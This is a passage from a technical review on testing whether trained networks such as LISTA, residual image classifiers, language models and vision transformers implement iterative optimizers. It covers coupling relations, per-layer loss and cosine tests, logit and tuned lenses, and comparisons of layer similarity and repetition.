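The same matrix fails for the Lasso. In the two-column example, the matrix has columns (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each has an inner product of 1 with its own dictionary column and 0 with the other, so a single layer with a step size of 1 and no threshold recovers any signal. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) come from the signals (1, 0) and (−0.75, 1.25), whose Lasso solutions are (0.9, 0) and (−0.5, 1). To reach these solutions, the network would have to shrink the active coefficients by 0.1 for the first input and by 0.25 for the second.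 But at its fixed point, a layer with this matrix shrinks all active coefficients by the same amount, λβ/α, whatever the input. In tests with 64 × 256 dictionaries, Ablin and colleagues found that ALISTA did not converge when they trained it to minimize the Lasso.

Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, isolated the effect of the training goal by training the same network on either the true signals or the Lasso objective. The network had 120 ISTA layers and recovered 300 coefficients from 210 noisy measurements. Only the step sizes were learnable, with each threshold fixed at λ times the step size. Training on the true signals gave more accurate recovery than ISTA but failed to minimize the Lasso objective. Training on the objective gave almost the same solution as ISTA in fewer steps. The step sizes learned from the signals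 were large for the first 20 layers and then small, while those learned from the objective zigzagged around 2.1/L for the first 40 layers.

In both networks, every layer has ISTA's matrices and the matching threshold, so both would pass tests for coupling and for alignment with the dictionary, even though only one minimizes the Lasso. A layer's weights show which states it would leave unchanged, but a network with a fixed number of layers may stop at a different state.

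The training goal may also be harder to detect in other problems. Nagahisa and colleagues repeated the comparison with hard thresholding, where the objective has many local minima. Networks trained for either goal reached lower objective values than the original algorithm. The two groups also had similar recovery accuracy, so a researcher could not have used these results to tell which goal a network was trained for.

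### Why early layers can look different

The theorems of Chen and Ablin apply only in the limit of large depth. LISTA gains most of its speed in the early layers, where there is good reason for the learned updates to differ from ISTA's.

ISTA uses the same step size in every direction, 0.625 in the two-column example. This suits the direction (1, 1), where the squared error has a curvature of 1.6, but the curvature along (1, −1) is only 0.4, which would allow a step of 2.5. The estimate therefore moves slowly along (1, −1), which is roughly its direction of travel from (0.656, 0.219) to (0.9, 0). Preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, can give each direction its own step size. However, soft-thresholding acts on each coefficient separately, while these directions involve both coefficients.

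Moreau and Bruna (2016), in *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via matrix factorization*, explained LISTA's speed as a compromise between these demands. A layer can work in rotated coordinates that nearly separate the directions of high and low curvature, as long as the rotation hardly changes the sum of absolute values. In the two-column example, separating the directions completely takes a 45-degree rotation, which turns (0.9, 0) into two coefficients of about 0.64 and raises the sum from 0.9 to 1.27. The rotated layer would therefore penalize the sparse answer too heavily.

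Their bound on the objective after one step contains a term for imperfect separation and a term for distorting the penalty. The first shrinks with the square of the distance to the solution, while the second shrinks more slowly. Rotation is therefore most useful far from the solution. Close to it, the best choice is hardly any rotation, so the method returns to ISTA. This argument compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that a rotated layer is faster.

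The experiments support the explanation, though. Moreau and Bruna built a restricted version of LISTA that could take only rotated steps of this kind, and it performed almost as well as LISTA. Both gained most in their first layers and later progressed at ISTA's rate. On images of handwritten digits, 12 layers matched more than 1,000 iterations of ISTA. They then made a dictionary from Fourier waves, for which the separating rotation spreads a sparse vector over many coefficients. After four layers, the learned networks were no better than ISTA.

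A layer that outputs its estimate in rotated coordinates can violate the coupling relation in the original coordinates while still taking an optimization step. A large gap in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against optimization.

Untied layers can also depart from ISTA by handling different parts of the problem. Xin and colleagues studied dictionaries whose columns resemble one another, so it is hard to tell which ones produced the input. If all columns share a common component, a network with tied layers can learn to cancel it, though this loses a little of the information in the input. Cancellation no longer works if the columns form many tight clusters, each with its own common component.

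For such dictionaries, Xin and colleagues constructed a network with untied layers. The early layers find the active clusters, the later layers find the active columns within them, and a record of which clusters are active is carried forward from layer to layer. They proved that, if the clusters and the columns within them are distinct enough, this network finds the right columns in a finite number of steps, even where the standard algorithm fails.

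They also trained a 20-layer untied network on 20 measurements and 100 correlated columns. It identified the active columns more often than ISTA or earlier unrolled networks, but it used a different loss, different starting weights and connections that skip layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much untying the weights helped. The theoretical construction matters more for detection because it solves a sparse recovery problem through successive steps, yet its early and late layers do different jobs. A search for one relation that holds at every depth could therefore miss it.

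### Using the relations on an unknown network

Even a perfect coupling relation does not show that a layer optimizes anything, because it makes the true signal a fixed point without ensuring that nearby estimates converge to it. Reversing the sign of Wₑ in the two-column example and setting S = I − WₑW gives S the rows (1.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 1.625). Without thresholding, this layer still leaves the true signal unchanged, but it increases any error in the estimate by at least 25%.

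A direct mapping can also pass the coupling test. With ALISTA's matrix, a step size of 1 and no threshold, the two-column network has S = 0, which satisfies the relation exactly. It produces the answer in one layer without using any previous estimate. This shortcut cannot work for every signal when there are more coefficients than measurements, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it shows why coupling should count as only one piece of evidence.

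The theorems also give no expected gap at layer 16 or 40, so there is no universal cutoff for a small one. One possible control is to repeat the calculation with a wrong dictionary. Swapping the two columns in the example raises the gap from 0 to 0.5, measured as the largest error it can cause relative to the size of the signal. In a trained network, a gap that falls with depth only for the right dictionary would be more convincing than a single small gap.

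A researcher studying an unknown network may not have the dictionary, but can still test part of the relation if both matrices of a layer are available. With 250 measurements and 500 coefficients, WₑW has rank at most 250, so S must leave at least 250 independent directions of the estimate unchanged. An arbitrary matrix of this size would almost never do so. The researcher could also solve for the dictionary that best fits one layer and check whether it fits the others. This test works even if the layers differ, since each can have its own Wₑ as long as they share a dictionary.

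Knowledge of the layer's form is harder to do without, because the researcher has to know which weights act on the input, which act on the estimate, and which coordinates hold the estimate. Rescaling the coefficients can hide the relation, because it also rescales the columns of the dictionary. A standard transformer, which receives its input only once, may have no separate matrix corresponding to Wₑ. Attention also makes a layer's effect depend on the text, so no fixed pair of matrices describes the update. The property behind coupling, that a layer should leave a correct answer almost unchanged, can still carry over to such a network. A researcher who can locate the estimate in the network's state can test this property from the layer's outputs without identifying its matrices.

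## Follow the estimate from layer to layer

A researcher can record a network's intermediate states during a forward pass. If the network refines an estimate, the estimate should improve from one layer to the next. However, ordinary networks can show this steady improvement without containing an optimizer, and networks built from optimizers often don't show it.

### Four measurements

Early readout applies the network's final decoder to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. The loss per layer measures how far these early outputs are from the correct answer. The relative size of an update is its length divided by the length of the state it changes. The cosine test compares the direction of an update with the gradient of the loss at that state. A cosine of −1 means that the update points in the direction of steepest descent, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to the gradient.

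ISTA in the two-column example shows what to expect from a real optimizer. Its state is the estimate itself, so early readout needs no decoder, and the Lasso objective falls at every step. The second, third and fourth updates are 21%, 14% and 10% as long as the estimate, and each points exactly opposite the gradient of the Lasso objective (cosine −1).

For a network with no known objective, researchers usually run the cosine test with the training loss instead, which changes what the result means.

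### Why training pushes updates downhill

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained why the updates of a residual network should tend to reduce its loss. Each block adds an update fₗ(hₗ) to the state hₗ. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier to a state h. If the update is small, one can treat the loss near hₗ as a straight slope (a first-order Taylor expansion), which gives

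ℒ(hₗ₊₁) ≈ ℒ(hₗ) + fₗ(hₗ) · ∇ℒ(hₗ).

Repeating this for every block from layer i to the final state hₙ gives

ℒ(hₙ) ≈ ℒ(hᵢ) + Σ fₗ(hₗ) · ∇ℒ(hₗ), where the sum runs from l = i to n − 1.

Training reduces the left side. It can do this by making the products on the right negative, which means each update points less than 90 degrees from the downhill direction.

This tendency is fairly weak. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update, so it is unreliable for blocks that change the state a lot. Training can also lower the sum without making every product negative, since one block may raise the loss if a later block lowers it by more. An update 89 degrees from the downhill direction still makes the product negative, although it hardly resembles gradient descent.

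### Experiments on image classifiers

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the argument on four residual networks, with 10 to 54 blocks, that sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 10 or 100 classes. The average cosine was consistently negative, especially in the later blocks. For the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees from the downhill direction.

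In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, while later blocks changed it much less. Removing the first block from these networks ruined their accuracy, but removing most of the later ones barely affected it. The contrast was weaker in the other two networks, where extra layers between groups of blocks also transform the state. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mostly build new features and later blocks mostly refine them.

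Early readout supported this division. With the final classifier attached to each block in the last part of the network, accuracy rose gradually from block to block. The gains came largely from borderline images, defined as those where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer between right and wrong. Each of the last blocks corrected many borderline images that the previous block had misclassified, but the loss increased on images that were already classified correctly.

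They then applied the last block of the trained 110-layer network 20 more times. At first the state grew out of control, so they scaled down the block's output. After that, the cosine stayed negative at every extra step and the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, averaged over four runs. But only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was about five images, and the loss on the full test set increased. ISTA can take extra steps without rescaling, so the experiment is weak evidence that the block had learned a step toward a fixed point.

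If the later blocks all perform the same refinement, one block applied repeatedly should be able to replace them. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by sharing weights among all blocks from the fifth onward in each of the network's three stages. In their first attempt, repeating the same operation made the states explode at the start of training, and the network did worse on validation images than a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Sharing worked better when each use of the block had its own normalization settings, which control the scale of the signal.

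| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, separate weights | 0.47 | 7.14% | 30.08% |
| 38 layers, separate weights | 0.57 | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 56 layers, separate weights | 0.86 | 6.53% | 28.99% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | 1.74 | 6.13% | 27.54% |
| 110 layers, shared blocks | 0.57 | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 146 layers, shared blocks | 0.58 | 6.82% | 29.49% |
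| 182 layers, shared blocks | 0.58 | 6.97% | 29.33% |

The 110-layer network with shared blocks made fewer errors than the 38-layer network on CIFAR-10 but slightly more on CIFAR-100. More repetitions helped on CIFAR-100 and hurt on CIFAR-10. The 110-layer network with separate weights did best on both, so its later blocks apparently compute something that one repeated block cannot. These results don't show how similar the separate blocks are, which a recurrence index would measure more directly.

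### Steady progress without an optimizer

Negative cosines are poor evidence for a learned optimizer, because the Taylor argument predicts them in almost any trained residual network, whether or not the network represents an objective. The argument assumes only that the network has residual connections and that training reduces a loss at the output.

The gradient in the test also depends on the correct label, which the network never receives. ISTA's gradient depends only on the input, the dictionary and the current estimate. A classifier given a photo of a cat can't compute the gradient of the loss for the label "cat" unless it has already identified the cat. The classifier's updates align with the measured gradient because its answers are usually right, so the alignment doesn't show that it computes a gradient.

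Even a direct mapping, which computes the answer in one step, can pass all four tests. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input (1, 0) by a matrix to get the signal (1, 0), as the two-column network with ALISTA's matrix does, and stores the result. Each of the next ten layers adds a tenth of the stored answer to an output that starts at zero. The output moves from (0.1, 0) after the first addition to (1, 0) after the tenth, and the loss falls at every layer. Relative to the output before it, the update shrinks from 100% at the second addition to 11% at the tenth. Every update has a cosine of −1 with the gradient of the squared error.

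*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work which found that class separation in trained classifiers improves by a roughly constant factor per layer. An optimizer that reduces its error by a constant factor at each step would produce a similar pattern.

Language models give the same result as image classifiers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the cosine test on Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, so the updates were within about 3 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient. This is still far from chance, since only 5% of random directions in such a large space would have a cosine below −0.0006. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) measured the loss after each layer of GPT-2 on a set of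 idioms and found that nearly every layer reduced it on average. The Taylor argument predicts both results for a network with no internal objective.

### Unrolled optimizers without steady progress

In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) unrolled gradient descent on a least-squares problem, replacing each gradient step with a small trained network. They trained the whole network only on its final output. In their example, the estimates moved in opposite directions before jumping close to the solution in the last one or two layers. When they added noise at the third step, the final estimate was farther from the solution than the starting one.

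LISTA behaved similarly when Hadou and colleagues trained a ten-layer version to find sparse codes for grayscale photographs, using 10,000 iterations of ISTA to compute the correct codes. The estimate improved sharply in the first and last layers, but in the layers between them, both the estimate and the Lasso objective hardly improved. Training the layers one at a time gave a similar pattern, so layerwise training does not guarantee steady progress, though it may have helped Chen and colleagues' networks.

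To change this, Hadou and colleagues added a descent constraint for each layer:

average ‖zₗ − z*‖ ≤ (1 − ε) × average ‖zₗ₋₁ − z*‖,

where z* is the correct code. With ε = 0.05, every layer had to reduce the average distance to the solution by at least 5%. The training procedure gave each constraint a penalty weight, which it raised for as long as the layer violated the constraint. It also added noise between layers, so that each layer learned to improve estimates that were slightly off the usual path.

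The constrained LISTA matched the ordinary one at the final layer, but its estimates approached the solution gradually. It was also more robust to noise added to the input images. Training ordinary LISTA with the same noise between layers did not give it this advantage. When the researchers left only the first layer unconstrained, that layer moved the estimate away from the solution, and the later layers brought it back.

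The ordinary LISTA is arguably not a false negative, since a network that makes most of its progress in two layers may no longer be an optimizer. Anyone calibrating a detection method should therefore check that a planted solver behaves like one. The constrained LISTA is a better positive control than the ordinary LISTA.

The choice of quantity matters too, because two networks can look alike on one measure and differ on another. Hadou and colleagues also unrolled an algorithm that fills in the missing center of a face photograph. The images improved from layer to layer with or without constraints. The algorithm is also meant to make the image more probable under a learned model of faces, but only the constrained network did so steadily.

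FISTA doesn't go steadily downhill, and some other solvers are supposed to climb. A common method for problems with constraints minimizes a function over the possible solutions while maximizing the same function over a set of penalty weights, one for each constraint. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) builds an unrolled network for each of these two tasks. Without constraints on their layers, both networks wandered widely and missed the maximum. With constraints on their layers, the minimizing network mostly descended and the maximizing network mostly climbed, with mild oscillations. A test that requires every layer to lower a loss would wrongly reject the maximizing network.

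Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, applied descent constraints to ordinary transformers. They attached the same classifier to every layer and required the average loss to fall by a set fraction from one layer to the next. One model was RoBERTa, a pretrained 24-layer language model, which they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Without constraints, its loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the 19th. With constraints, the loss fell steadily, and accuracy declined more slowly as noise in the input increased.

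The benefits varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, an AI judge preferred the constrained version's answers 50% of the time on clean inputs and 70% of the time on very noisy ones. The constraints made less difference on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On video denoising, constrained models did better in five of nine comparisons, about the same in three and slightly worse in one.

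These transformers pass the loss-per-layer test because their training required it, so a steady fall in loss doesn't show that they represent an objective. The unconstrained RoBERTa may still represent one despite its late drop in loss.

### Reading a language model's prediction early

For language models, early readout is called the logit lens. According to Belrose and colleagues, the writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 using GPT-2. The method takes the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) and applies it to earlier states. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions converged more or less steadily on the final one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading "A B C A B". The correct next token, C, might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach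 first place at the last layer.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores its information in the format of the last one. Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption often fails. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens was systematically biased toward some tokens. Its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

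Their alternative, the tuned lens, translates each layer's state before decoding it:

prediction at layer l = decoder(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

Here Aₗ is a learned matrix and bₗ a learned offset. Belrose and colleagues trained both to reproduce the model's final output rather than predict the correct next token, because a lens trained on the correct token might learn things that the model had not. In all the models they tested, the tuned lens gave more accurate predictions than the logit lens, with much less bias. The directions in the state that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output.

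Even a well-trained lens produces a prediction at every layer, whether or not the model uses it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, decoded tokens represent at most information that someone could recover from the state. The shape of the curve can also depend on the lens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared lens readings with the effects of injecting information at different layers. In larger models, the trained lens readings peaked at or next to the intermediate layer where an injection worked best, while the logit lens readings kept rising until the last layer. The trained lenses were better at picking this layer only when the injection was too strong, and the logit lens worked adequately on GPT-2. Still, a steady rise under the logit lens is not enough to show that an estimate is improving.

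One control is to change the decoder. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) did this for models that generate their output in a single pass. A second decoder, trained only on the final state, showed the same gradual convergence as the model's own, while a random one did not, so not every linear map produces the pattern. However, both decoders that showed convergence fit the final state, so the earlier states may simply be moving toward its format.

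The format can also change suddenly. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) found that the error in recovering the previous token from a 12-layer transformer's state rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, as the model discarded information about that token and shifted to predicting the next one. A jump in early readout at late layers may therefore reflect a change in what the state stores. Comparisons across training have a similar problem, because *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that early in training a model's state can contain information that its decoder cannot yet read out.

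Finally, a prediction can settle while the rest of the state is still changing, since some directions in the state hardly affect the output. *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) proves a related result about network size. As a residual network becomes wider and deeper, its outputs approach those of an infinitely large network faster than its hidden states do, because errors in the state reach the output through only a few directions. For a state with 4,096 dimensions, the main random error term is 64 times smaller in the bound for the outputs than in the bound for the hidden states. The theorem doesn't cover convergence from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to expect predictions to settle early in a forward pass, but it shows why similar outputs don't imply similar states.

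### How language models use their depth

Some studies of language models describe a process that sounds like iterative optimization. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Guess-then-Refine" process, in which the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), predictions settled between 61% and 90% of the way through the network, and later for rare tokens than for common ones. Tuned lenses showed the same delay in five Pythia models.

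An optimizer that started from the most common tokens would need more steps to reach a rare one. But a direct mapping could show the same pattern if its early layers had gathered little context, since common tokens are then the best available prediction. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether later updates respond to what earlier ones achieved.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide some evidence on this from Llama 3.1 70B, which they studied mainly on mathematical word problems. Around the middle of the network, the relative size of the updates dropped sharply. The updates also began to strengthen what was already in the state, whereas earlier ones had tended to erase it. They measured this with the cosine between each update and the state, not the cosine with the loss gradient. From about the same point, the logit lens's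 predictions moved rapidly toward the final ones.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how the later updates changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the final prediction just as much. They concluded that the second half refines the prediction through largely independent adjustments.

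ISTA would respond differently. Skipping the second step in the two-column example makes the third step start from the old estimate and add (0.094, −0.094) instead of (0.070, −0.070). The update is about a third larger because the residual is larger. ISTA corrects itself because each update depends on the remaining error, and the late layers of Llama show little sign of this dependence. However, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later layers of a transformer partly compensate for damage to earlier ones. This compensation may be limited to particular layers or tasks, so it is hard to say how much it supports the idea of a general solver.

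A solver with a fixed number of layers should finish early on easy problems and still be making useful changes in its last layers on hard ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in questions that require several facts in sequence and in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. In both cases, the important computation took place at depths that did not depend on the difficulty. They also used the states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict those of a 14-billion-parameter one, and the predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers.

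This may result from how large language models learn, since their architecture allows other behavior. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, the models did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that contributed substantially to the computation stayed about the same as the models grew and did not increase on harder tasks. It was also no higher in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which suggests that these models improve by producing more text rather than by computing more for each token.

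## Check whether different layers repeat the same step

An estimate can improve from layer to layer even if every layer does something different, so steady improvement alone doesn't show that a network is iterating. The steps of an iterative algorithm resemble one another. ISTA, for example, applies the same formula at its eighth step as at its first. Finding that layers with separate weights compute the same step would therefore be additional evidence of iteration.

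Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that neighboring layers share a task, to explain results by Veit and colleagues. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, which is chance for ten classes. Removing a layer from a residual network did little harm, and shuffling layers in a 110-layer one raised the error only gradually. If every layer in a residual network built new features out of the previous layer's features, these changes would probably do more harm.

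Residual image classifiers consist of a few stages, and the state keeps the same size within each stage. According to Greff and colleagues, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the other blocks refine it. New features appear only at the next stage. If aᵢᵏ is the value of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ is the value it is heading for, then the estimates should be right on average:

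average over inputs of (aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ) = 0.

To test this, they ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the first three of the four stages, the average error was close to zero and the errors varied less from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks underestimated the features.

An average error of zero is weak evidence, because whether ISTA produces it depends on the inputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) produce mirror-image estimates, so their errors cancel at every step. With (1, 0) alone, the first estimate of the first coefficient is 0.3375 too low. The narrowing spread is also inconclusive if the stage's last output stands in for the unknown target. Blocks that each added an unrelated random update would also get closer to that output, because fewer updates would remain. The experiment is consistent with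 blocks that work on the same features, but it doesn't show that they apply the same operation.

### Why separate weights matter

A looped model repeats its step by design, even before training and on tasks where iteration is useless. In an untied network, the layers normally start from different random weights, and training can change each layer differently. If the layers end up computing the same function, something about the task or the training favored repetition.

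Layers can become alike without implementing an iterative algorithm, either because they started with the same weights or because training randomly skipped some of them. A researcher should therefore also run every test of repetition on the untrained network.

The most direct test is to compare the layers' weights. A researcher can also replace one layer with another and check whether the network still works, which compares what the layers do even if their weights are arranged differently. The least direct test is to train a new block and apply it repeatedly in place of several of the original layers. If this works, repeating one block can do the same job, but the original layers may do it differently.

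### Compare the weights

The usual measure is the cosine between two weight matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 for identical matrices and close to 0 for large unrelated ones. However, two layers can have a cosine of 0 and still compute the same function. Suppose a block computes

f(h) = V · max(Uh, 0),

where U sends the state to a set of hidden units and V turns their activity into an update. Let U have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second block has the same hidden units in the opposite order, so the rows of U and the columns of V are swapped. Both blocks give the same output for every input, but the cosine between their U matrices is 0. Even ten hidden units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and two layers that start from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same one.

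Rescaling causes a similar problem. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged. But doing this to the first unit in the example gives a cosine of only 0.77 between the old and new U matrices.

A low cosine similarity between two layers is therefore weak evidence against repetition until the researcher has matched their hidden units, for example by searching for the order that aligns the layers best. Running the same search on random layers gives a baseline, which is needed because the best of millions of orders will look better than chance even when the layers are unrelated. Residual connections make the matching easier, because all blocks read from and add to the same state, so only the units inside each block can change order. In an untied LISTA, by contrast, one layer can reorder the coefficients as long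 as the next layer accounts for the new order.

The comparison should also use only what each layer adds to the state. In the two-column example, an ISTA layer with step size t has S = I − tWᵀW. Layers with step sizes of 0.625 and 1 both take gradient steps on the same squared error, but their S matrices have a cosine of only 0.71. Subtracting the identity matrix leaves −tWᵀW, and the cosine rises to exactly 1.

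Savarese and Maire (2019), in *Learning Implicitly Recurrent CNNs Through Parameter Sharing*, avoided the matching problem by building networks whose layers share a set of templates. The weights of layer i are a mixture,

W⁽ⁱ⁾ = α₁⁽ⁱ⁾T⁽¹⁾ + … + αₖ⁽ⁱ⁾T⁽ᵏ⁾,

where training learns both the templates T and each layer's coefficients α. Two layers with the same coefficients have the same weights in the same order. Savarese and Maire collected the similarities between all pairs of layers in a layer similarity matrix, with entries

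similarity(i, j) = |α⁽ⁱ⁾ · α⁽ʲ⁾| / (‖α⁽ⁱ⁾‖ ‖α⁽ʲ⁾‖).

Dividing by the lengths removes differences in scale, which don't affect the output of a network with normalization layers. Taking the absolute value is riskier when looking for an optimizer, because it gives a layer and its negative a similarity of 1, even though reversing a gradient step turns descent into ascent.

In one of Savarese and Maire's CIFAR-10 classifiers, six layers in each stage shared four templates. After training, many pairs of layers had a similarity close to 1, well above the average of about 0.42 that four random coefficients per layer would give. When Savarese and Maire replaced the six layers of the second stage with a loop of two layers, the error rose by only 0.02%.

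In a deeper network, where ten layers shared eight templates, the similar layers were typically two apart. A residual block in these networks contains two layers, so the repeated unit was apparently the block. Comparing only neighboring layers would have missed this pattern. The layers were dissimilar before training, so the pattern came from training, and much of it appeared within the first 5 of 200 passes through the training data.

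Ordinary convolutional networks showed no such similarity between layers. Savarese and Maire point out that without templates, training would have to align every weight separately. A layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 9,216 weights, while a layer in the template networks has only a few coefficients. But layers can look dissimilar even if they compute the same function, because their units may be in different orders, so this result doesn't rule out repetition in ordinary networks.

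Savarese and Maire also trained 20-layer networks to mark the shortest paths between two points on a grid with obstacles, a task that a simple repeated procedure can solve. The network with templates did better than the ordinary one and adapted faster when the points moved farther apart. Adding a reward for similar layers quickly made all the layers nearly identical. This sped up learning on the easiest examples, but the network had trouble adapting to harder ones, so some freedom for the layers to differ was useful even on this task.

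### Remove and swap layers

*Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* (Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2024) defines three indices for residual networks, each of which summarizes a curve of classification error as a single number.

| Index | Procedure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Pass the state after each block directly to the next stage | 0 if every early readout is at chance, 1 if the first block already reaches the final error |
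| Recurrence | Remove one block at a time and compare the error with that from removing the last block | 1 if it makes no difference which block is missing, 0 if removing any block reduces the network to chance |
| Divergence | Apply the last block of a stage up to 16 more times | Near 0 if the extra steps do no harm, higher if the error grows |

Lippl and colleagues measured these properties in six 101-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an average error of 5.2%. In every stage, the state approached its final value smoothly. The recurrence index was close to 1, because removing any block except the first had little effect. But applying a stage's last block extra times worked poorly in every stage. They concluded that residual networks can express iterative solutions but do not learn them under conventional training.

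They showed that such solutions are possible by writing one out. The problem was to recover a number z from x = αz. The block multiplies its current estimate by α, compares the result with x and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error. With α = 1.5, x = 1.5 and a fraction of 0.3, the estimate goes from 1.5 to 1.275 to 1.151 and converges to the answer, 1. When they trained residual networks on a two-number version of this problem, the networks reached the answer, but running the last block again moved the estimate past it at the same speed. This happened even in a network whose blocks all shared weights.

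The high recurrence index says less than its name suggests. The direct mapping in the last section, which adds a tenth of a stored answer ten times, would also score 1, since removing any one addition leaves (0.9, 0). Lippl and colleagues' own experiments show the same weakness. They trained a range of networks between fully untied and fully tied, using the update

update for block t = (1 − λ) × its own gradient + λ × the average gradient of all blocks in the stage.

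With λ = 0 the blocks learn separately, and with λ = 1 and identical starting weights they stay identical. The recurrence index was close to 1 across the whole range of λ, so it could not distinguish networks that repeat one block exactly from networks whose blocks learned separately. Removing a single block apparently does little harm to any of these networks.

Stronger coupling did affect the other two indices. The networks generally converged earlier and diverged less, although fully tied networks were an exception. Stronger coupling also increased classification error, both on CIFAR-10 and on images of overlapping digits. Limiting how much each block's output could change with its input nearly eliminated divergence, but usually raised the error too. Training on these tasks therefore does little to favor an iterative method. Lippl and colleagues suggest that tasks which require combining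 information from distant parts of an image might give a different result.

Swapping layers is a more demanding test than removing them, because the replacement can also do damage. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) swapped layers in DINOv2, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They first divided its 12 layers into phases, each a run of neighboring layers with similar states. Replacing up to three layers with others from the same phase preserved accuracy, while replacing them with layers from a different phase made the model collapse.

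This experiment used the original weights without retraining, so it is direct evidence about DINOv2 itself. A comparison with deletion would strengthen it, because if deleting a layer is as harmless as replacing it, the replacement may not be doing the missing layer's work. State norms also grow with depth, so the collapse may instead occur because a layer from another phase receives inputs that are larger or smaller than those it was trained on.

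### Train a shared block as a replacement

Jacobs and colleagues' main claim is the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis. It holds that a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce what a trained vision transformer computes. If f_ℓ(x) is the state after layer ℓ for image x, there should be blocks B₁ to Bₖ, with k much smaller than the number of layers, such that

average ‖f_ℓ(x) − Bₖ(…B₁(x)…)‖ ≤ ε for every layer ℓ,

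where each block runs a fixed number of times and the repetitions add up to ℓ. Requiring a match at every layer excludes a network that gives the right output by a completely different route.

To test the hypothesis, they trained surrogates of the 12-layer DINOv2. The two-block surrogate used one block for layers 1 to 7 and another for layers 8 to 12. The three-block surrogate split the second group into layers 8 to 10 and 11 to 12. Each block first learned to reproduce its own group of layers, with gradually less help from the original states. They then joined the blocks and trained them together, with each step starting from the surrogate's own previous output.

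Measured with linear probes, the two-block surrogate kept 96% of DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy and the three-block one kept 98%. Linear probes are simple predictors trained on a frozen network's output.

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Surrogate | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
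| Surrogate | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Surrogate | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| DINOv2, small size | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

The small DINOv2 in the last row, a narrower network with separate weights in every layer, also reaches 96% of the base model's accuracy. It does better than all three surrogates at outlining objects and estimating depth. A surrogate that keeps most of the base model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the base model's layers repeat the same step.

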